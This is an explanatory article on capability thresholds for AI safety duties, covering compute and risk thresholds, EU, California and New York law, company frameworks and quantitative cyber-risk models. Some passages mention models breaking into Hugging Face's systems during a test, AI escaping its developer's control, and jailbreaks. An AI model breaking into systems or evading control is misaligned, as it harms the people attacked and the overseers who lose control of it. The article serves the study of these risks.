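# Capability thresholds for AI safety obligations: how to set them, and whether they still matter once others cross them

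## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which specified duties begin. The duties usually fall on the developer and can include stronger security around the model, testing by outsiders, or a delay in release. AI companies write such thresholds into their own safety policies, and some recent laws require them to. Biology laboratories follow a similar rule, with stricter containment required for deadlier germs. But biologists normally know which germ they are handling, while AI developers find out what a new model can do only by testing it, after they have paid for most of the training.

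People disagree about where to put the line and how to tell that a model has crossed it. They also disagree about whether the line still serves a purpose once other developers and states have crossed it. It helps to have one complete threshold in view, so suppose that an invented company, Northfield, adopts this rule. If any Northfield model can take over the control system of a typical water utility without human help, Northfield will sell access only to vetted customers until an outside auditor confirms that its misuse filters work. Northfield will decide the matter by giving the model ten attempts on a replica network and counting three successes as a yes. The rule has five parts:

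- the danger: an attacker cuts off or poisons a town's water;
- the level of ability: taking over a typical utility's control system without human help;
- the test: three successes in ten attempts on the replica;
- the duty that follows: vetted customers only, until the auditor agrees to more;
- the actor under the duty: Northfield, and nobody else.

Any of these parts can fail even if the others work. If the replica is easier to break into than a real utility, a harmless model will reach the threshold. If Northfield's engineers give a dangerous model poor tools or instructions, it will score below the threshold. Vetting customers does not stop a thief from copying the model's files. And a second company with an equally capable model and no such rule can sell to the attacker Northfield turned away. Two people who favour "a threshold for cyberattacks" may have quite different rules in mind,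 so it helps to ask which of the five parts a proposal specifies.

### Capability, risk and compute

Northfield's rule is a capability threshold in the strict sense because it concerns only what the model can do. Whether a model meets the threshold doesn't depend on whether the company has ten customers or ten million, and an outsider with access to the model can check it. But a model's ability doesn't determine how much harm it does. A model that could take over a water utility does no damage on a locked computer, and the rule alone doesn't measure how much damage to expect elsewhere.

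A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is prepared to accept, such as no more than one extra successful attack on a water utility every fifty years. Whether a model stays within the limit depends partly on conditions outside the model, such as how many groups would misuse it and who has access. Suppose twenty groups a year would attempt such an attack, and Northfield's model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. With open access, the model would add 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 successful attacks a year, which is twenty times the limit. If vetting turns away nineteen of the twenty groups, the figure falls to 0.02 a year, and the same model just meets the limit. This calculation is hard to do in practice because nobody has a reliable count of the groups or a reliable estimate of how much the model changes their chances.

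A compute threshold is a stated amount of training computation at which duties begin. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For a common type of language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which it trains). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a much smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, but can test the model's abilities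 only once training has begun. Researchers disagree about how closely the total corresponds to how dangerous a model is.

The step from 1 to 3 per cent in the water example is a case of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Those other tools are the baseline. Northfield's model may offer a lot of uplift over a search engine and a shelf of manuals but almost none over a rival's model that is nearly as good, so its uplift can fall even if the model does not change. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available from other sources, and the claim that thresholds become moot is largely a claim about the baseline.

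A model's release condition is who can use it and how. A developer may keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers, open it to the public through a website, or publish its weights (its parameters). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Most safeguards, the measures that limit theft or misuse, work only while the developer controls access to the model. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests and use it without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

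### From a Senate hearing to the Seoul commitments

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. When senators asked where to set the threshold, he said an amount of computation would be easiest. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate, and said the ability to help create novel biological agents was a good candidate. He wanted a different framework for less capable models so that regulation would not stop open-source programmers, individual researchers or start-ups.

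Congress passed no such law, and companies acted first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Each tied stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities that the company itself would test for. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that took the approach Altman had called easiest, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 figure and much of the order's wording.

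At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a promise that no government could enforce. Each would publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and they did not agree on where to set them.

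### The triggers in force

The European Union has the oldest statute that specifically covers the most advanced models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes it as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", which is formally correct. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as of July 2026, a model with "high impact capabilities" is classified as one "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. Recital 111, available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is an odd capability threshold because it is defined relative to other models on the market rather than by any particular danger. It rises as the leading models improve, so an unchanged model could in principle fall below it without becoming any safer.

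In practice, training compute mostly determines which models face extra duties. Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue in the notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it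 runs on. These duties also apply to open-source developers, who are exempt from several of the Act's ordinary paperwork requirements.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The presumption dates from 2023. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had already urged an update, and tens of models were on course to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission had not committed to updating it, and the threshold is still 10^25 in the July text.

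California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, starts from a figure ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the Biden order. Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

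New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats the 10^26 definition and the $500 million threshold. It is stricter than California's law in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring them to describe their frameworks "in detail". An earlier version would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature dropped that ban in negotiations.

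#### Which computation counts

California and New York use the same sentence to define which computation counts toward the threshold. It adds to the original training run any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company cannot stay under 10^26 by stopping the first run early and doing the rest of the work in later stages. Both laws also apply to a developer that has started training and intends to use that much computation, so duties can begin before there is a finished model to test.

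The EU measures "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and the European Commission has specified what this includes. Providers count the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), including samples they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers exclude the computation used for safety evaluations, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data.

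They also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which means teaching a smaller model from the outputs of a larger one. A small model can therefore gain much of the larger model's skill while almost none of the larger model's FLOP counts toward its total. The two state laws do not mention distillation or synthetic data. The Commission treats companies that modify someone else's model as providers in their own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. Under the state laws, the test is whether the person has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 definition, which on a plain reading exempts a company that lightly adapts another's model.

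#### Who sets the level of ability

The California legislature set some of the five parts in the Northfield rule, but left the level of ability and the test to the company. It defined the actor by computation and revenue, and the danger as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to that incident by providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The company's framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company applies safeguards in response.

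New York's law leaves the same points undefined. Neither state sets a minimum level or forbids the release of a model above it. Both require a company to follow its own framework, and in New York a breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This can disadvantage cautious companies, because a company with a cautious threshold risks a penalty whenever it falls short of its promises, while one with a very high threshold may never reach the point where its promises apply.

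The EU's arrangement is similar here, but the regulator is stronger. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which each provider defines its own risk tiers based on what a model can do. The Commission can assess the result and order changes.

A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" aimed at the most powerful and expensive models. The bill followed the advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and said governments should be able to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 accordingly requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Computation does well on both criteria. But the legislature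 also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

The two state laws exclude from catastrophic risk any risk from information that is already public in much the same form, provided that the public source is something "other than a foundation model", the statutory term for broadly trained, general models. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's model, to show that its model's answer adds nothing. For information, at least, the legislatures chose a baseline that does not shift when other developers catch up.

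### Pending bills and the White House Accord

Three federal bills under consideration in early December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Release would be the trigger under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model could be released. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set a starting threshold of 10^26 operations and added tiers based on revenue and AI spending, but its sponsors have since revised it.

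The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and companies take on its commitments by signing it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it mainly consists of measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

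## The case for drawing the line at dangerous capabilities

The main argument for a capability threshold is that it places extra duties on developers only when their models can do the dangerous thing. Until then, they only have to run the tests that show their models can't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He has since joined Anthropic and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's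 *Holden Karnofsky*.

Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. They need to agree only on what a developer should do if a dangerous capability appears. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away, or impossible, will expect it to require little more than some testing.

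A commitment made in advance also gives companies time to prepare. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, or get it to break its rules through certain patterns of dialogue. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to prevent this reliably without making the model refuse nearly everything. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service also takes a long time. A company that has named the capability and the safeguards can plan backwards from the date it expects to need those safeguards. Anthropic reported that its security and misuse teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

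Most large developers prefer capability thresholds to the alternatives, at least for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, presents them as a compromise because capabilities track danger more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than the likelihood and severity of harm.

### From a threat to a trigger

Only some dangers suit a capability threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for plausible threats that might arrive fairly soon and that carry a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt an easy one at once. AI-assisted fraud may not qualify, since banks would notice the early cases and could improve their detection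 before losses grew too large.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies similar criteria, but its definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the figures in California's law. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under state law without threatening harm on the scale OpenAI's thresholds are meant to address, although OpenAI says its other safety measures cover lesser harms. People also disagree about which dangers should have thresholds. Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for AI that dramatically increases the number of people whose votes or actions a persuasion campaign can change per dollar. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk did not fit its criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

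After choosing a danger, a developer describes an attacker and a harm. The attacker Karnofsky describes probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the relevant science. The harm is catastrophic damage from the release of a chemical or biological weapon.

The developer then identifies what stops this attacker today, which Karnofsky thinks is a lack of expertise. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and no especially rare materials, but few people know how to make them, and even fewer of those people want to. An expert might supply the missing skill remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. If this hypothesis is wrong, the threshold is in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials. Karnofsky accepts that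 strict controls on DNA synthesis, for example, might stop attackers who have excellent advice.

The obstacle determines which ability matters. If novices fail because they lack an expert adviser, the dangerous ability is advising them interactively and well enough to give them a substantial chance of success (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 per cent as an illustration). A model can know a lot of biology and still fall well short of this.

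Choosing a test is harder, because nobody can run the ideal experiment of asking novices to build a real weapon with and without the model. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, from the most realistic to the cheapest:

- novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen;
- novices work with a human expert over a chat service, and the testers later put the questions that came up to a model;
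- the model answers written questions about chemistry and biology.

Most tests in 2024 were of the kind that is easiest to run, which is informative mainly when the model does badly. A model that cannot answer the written questions is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the laboratory work, but one that answers them all may still be unable to do so. Karnofsky therefore wants to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test would be left to show this, so the developer should act as though the model had it.

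#### Warning levels and buffers

A developer that waits for clear proof will probably act too late. Testers may miss an ability that appears when someone else prompts the model differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Safeguards also take time to build, and the model may keep improving in the meantime. The usual remedy is a buffer, so that the duties start when tests suggest the capability is near. Northfield, the invented company whose threshold is three successful attacks in ten on a replica water utility, could book its outside auditor after the first success.

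OpenAI gets early warning by setting "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. A high score leads to a review, which can call for slower and more expensive tests, and OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model looks likely to cross the capability threshold. It may also act while still unsure whether a model has crossed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced stricter security for Astra, then unreleased, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the upper cyber threshold. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

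Buffers weaken the claim that harmless models carry no burden, because a wide buffer catches models that never become dangerous. A narrow buffer leaves little time to prepare. Neither Karnofsky nor the companies offer a formula for the width, which should depend on how fast models are improving and how long the safeguards take to build.

#### What happens after a crossing

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may deploy the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A team of testers checks the first requirement by trying to extract the advice, and approves the safeguards only if their attempts fail. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

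Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not automatically bar a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates a company's decision about whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from its later decision about whether it is acceptable to release the model or train it further with those safeguards in place. The second decision is closer to a judgement about risk, because it depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on both decisions. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, with oversight from a board committee.

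A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model and so can hardly meet either duty. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding open release above the weapons tripwire but does not settle the question. Open models have large benefits, and some risks might justify better security at a company but not the loss of those benefits.

### The companies' wordings

By May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum collected the wordings, six of its members had published biological thresholds based on the same idea, that a model should not give people with little expertise significant help towards a weapon. The table below paraphrases the threshold closest to this idea in each company's framework. The baselines for Microsoft and Meta come from the Forum's later report. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

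| Company and level | Who receives the help | What the help must do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic technical background in a relevant field | Meaningfully assist in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Significantly assist in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
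| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Significantly assist with laboratory protocols, so that the actor is much more able to cause mass casualties | None stated in the threshold |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Enable the person to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled actor | Significantly lower the barriers to making and delivering a known CBRN threat | Current tools, including open-weight models |
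| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Give them enough skill to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other advanced models |

Companies revise these documents often, and small changes in wording can matter. An earlier Google DeepMind threshold concerned help for a "non-expert", while the later one that the Forum recorded concerns help for a "low-resourced actor". A trained virologist with no money fits only the later description.

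Several companies add a higher threshold for more capable attackers. Anthropic's CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already employs experts. OpenAI has a higher level, Critical, for each of the three dangers it tracks. The next table compares both OpenAI levels with Karnofsky's tripwires from December 2024. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

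| Danger | Karnofsky's tripwires | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, or help a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging ones | Help novices to create known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production of a regulated or new one with no human involved |
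| Cyber operations | Dramatically strengthen the operations of a moderately resourced state, or greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new flaws | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal, in both cases without human guidance |
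| AI research | Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Match the effect of giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automate AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security around the model in all three areas. For biology and cyber operations, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. The High level for AI research is an early warning, because OpenAI wants to invest heavily in safety and security before research becomes fully automated. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

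Automated AI research fits the method less well because it can cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could appear faster than people can find and control them. The company can measure its own pace of research, so it can give a figure here that it cannot give for weapons. That figure is about four weeks for an advance comparable to the one from its o1 model to o3. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If research has to run at that speed for several months before it meets the measure, much of the acceleration has already happened.

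These appear to be OpenAI's most recent published thresholds, though the company has said it will change them. On 18 August 2026, after some of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the framework was being rewritten. In September OpenAI still judged Astra by the April 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside release. This puts more weight on what happens inside the company, whereas the 2025 safeguards for High models mostly applied to outside release.

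### Novice, expert and meaningful assistance

Whether a model reaches one of these thresholds often depends on what a few ordinary words mean, so companies can draw different conclusions from the same experiment. If a model helped biology undergraduates make a known pathogen, the students would probably be novices under OpenAI's definition and have the basic scientific background described in Anthropic's. Microsoft would probably call them medium-skilled, since it gives a science or engineering education as its example. That would put the model at Microsoft's High level instead of Critical.

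The term "expert" raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns novices and known threats, and its upper one concerns experts and new threats. A model that helps a trained microbiologist make a known pathogen much faster seems to fall between them. Microsoft has a Medium level for roughly this case. The gap may be small in practice, because a model that can help the microbiologist will often help beginners too. But advice an expert can use may be useless to someone who cannot tell when a culture has gone wrong, so testers cannot assume that results for one group apply to the other.

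"Meaningful", "significant" and "material" are vaguer still. Suppose that 2 of 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task with ordinary tools and 6 of 100 succeed with the model. Tripling the success rate sounds significant, but 94 novices still fail, so the result would not meet Amazon's requirement that novices succeed "reliably" or reach the 10 per cent in Karnofsky's illustration. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable and that this makes companies hard to compare.

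The choice of baseline can change whether a model crosses a threshold, even when everyone agrees on the rest of the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI compare a new model with the tools of a fixed year, so progress by other developers does not make its uplift look smaller. Microsoft and Meta include more recent AI models in the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, the total increase is ten points, even though no single model may have added a meaningful amount. A fixed baseline avoids this but can put a cautious company at a disadvantage when competitors ignore it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore allow themselves to reconsider their safeguards if another developer crosses the same threshold without comparable protection, but promise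 to remain more protective than that developer.

### Vague wording and tests that wear out

Critics object that thresholds worded this loosely hardly bind anyone. A company decides what counts as meaningful help, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework allows "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 version, argues that the framework does not specify a level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment. Karnofsky, writing from inside the movement, shares part of this criticism. He found that early company thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation, which mattered little while models failed even easy tests but would matter more as models improved.

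Defenders of general wording oppose writing a test score into the threshold because precise tests soon stop being informative. Models quickly reach the top score, a problem called saturation, and the test can then no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. Test questions and answers also end up in training data, so a model may score well from memory. For example, OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If the Critical threshold had been a score of 90 per cent on the original test, OpenAI would have had to treat Astra's score as decisive or rewrite the threshold mid-assessment.

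OpenAI avoids this by keeping the scores separate from the description of the capability. The description stays the same, while the company replaces the tests and their indicative thresholds as models improve. This is sensible engineering, but it lets the company change the most precise part of the rule without changing its public commitment. Anyone who wants to know how demanding the threshold is in practice has to read the test reports that accompany each model.

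Benchmark saturation is a good reason to keep test scores out of a threshold's wording, but a much weaker reason to leave "novice" and "meaningful" undefined. Karnofsky specifies his attacker's budget, deadline and level of education, and the 10 per cent chance of success does not depend on any particular test, so these figures would stay usable after models had mastered every current benchmark. They are only illustrations, and measuring them properly would take slow and expensive trials with real people. But an auditor could use them to show that a company had misapplied its own threshold, which is very difficult when the threshold requires only "meaningful" help.

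## The case for deriving the line from expected harm

Karnofsky's illustrative threshold, a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds, is easier to check than "meaningful" help. But whether the figure should be 10 per cent, rather than 2 or 30, depends on how many people would try, how much damage each success would do, and how much damage is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend deciding first how much damage is acceptable. A company or regulator would set a risk threshold, for example a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance of a cybercrime loss of a given size. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit without extra safeguards, and make those its capability thresholds. Daily decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a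 model can do are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause.

Other dangerous industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

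A limit on harm lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. Without one, a company could set a biological threshold that tolerates ten times as many expected deaths as its cyber threshold without noticing. Fixing the limit before seeing the estimate also makes it harder to argue afterwards that the result was acceptable. AI companies mostly lack such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 20 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. It gave partial credit for the framework's description of severe harm, but called for a maximum probability as well as a severity.

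A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and they have plenty of room to do so because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the total. Until the methods improve, they would still let the estimates inform decisions but not dictate them.

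### How the sum works

The basic calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, includes a simple version for ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The authors checked the inputs by working out what each gang member would earn, and got a plausible figure of about $150,000.

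Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this sum to look for minimum thresholds that every developer could share. They calculate the harm with AI, subtract the harm without it, and add up the differences across all the kinds of attack, or pathways:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product, without AI)

An attack's chance of success usually depends on several steps. If the attacker has to complete all of them, the overall chance is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. In one illustrative chain, an attacker breaks in (0.60), runs malicious code (0.50), gains higher privileges (0.70), moves to other machines (0.65), collects data (0.90), gets it out (0.85) and profits from it (0.80). Each step has at least a 50 per cent chance of success, but the overall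 chance is only 8.4 per cent.

Alternative routes to the same step raise the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker fails only if every route fails. Suppose a deceptive email works 40 per cent of the time and a software flaw, independently, 30 per cent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 per cent, so an estimate that includes only one route will be too low.

Assessors also have to consider whether abilities are correlated. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's chance of completing each of two steps is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. The average chance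 of completing both is 25 per cent if the two chances are independent, but 34 per cent if the model is either good at both steps or bad at both.

Finally, Anterola and colleagues account for the release condition by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a service open to the public, below 1 for restricted access and 2 for open weights. The same model can therefore be acceptable for internal use but unacceptable as a download. Under a capability threshold, that distinction depends on a later decision about safeguards.

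### What the cyber estimate depends on

Anterola and colleagues base their cyber estimate on other researchers' finding that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten pathways. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion a year.

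They then add a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and suppose that anyone can use it. Attempts to steal passwords rise by 20 per cent, or 16 million. If 12 per cent of the new attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 of harm, this adds $19.2 billion. All ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

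These inputs are illustrative. The authors themselves chose the split among pathways, the rise in attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors. They warn against using the numbers for release decisions without independent checks. The table shows how their results change with the release condition and the baseline.

| Release condition | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
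|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The exposure target also falls, from about 7 per cent of public access at the low baseline to 0.7 per cent at the high one. The authors make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion in every column. At the middle baseline, that harm would fall below $1 billion only if their assumed rise in attempts were nearly seventy times too large. The result for vetted customers is much more fragile, because the added harm would pass $1 billion if vetting let through a little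 over three times as much misuse as they assume.

Other choices push the total up or down:

- **Defence.** The estimate gives no credit for AI that helps defenders. If such tools cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.
- **Existing attackers.** The calculation counts only new attempts. If the 12 per cent success rate also applied to the password thieves already at work, that pathway would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.
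- **Success rate.** For serious intrusions into companies, the authors use the 60 per cent success rate that Mythos Preview achieved in a simulation. Their own step-by-step chain gives 8.4 per cent for the same quantity, a difference they leave unresolved. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The subtraction also leads to double counting, because the authors compare each model with a world without AI. Two companies with equally good models would each get a figure of $67.9 billion, although criminals who already had one model would gain little from the second. Comparing each model with existing ones would avoid this but allow the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns of.

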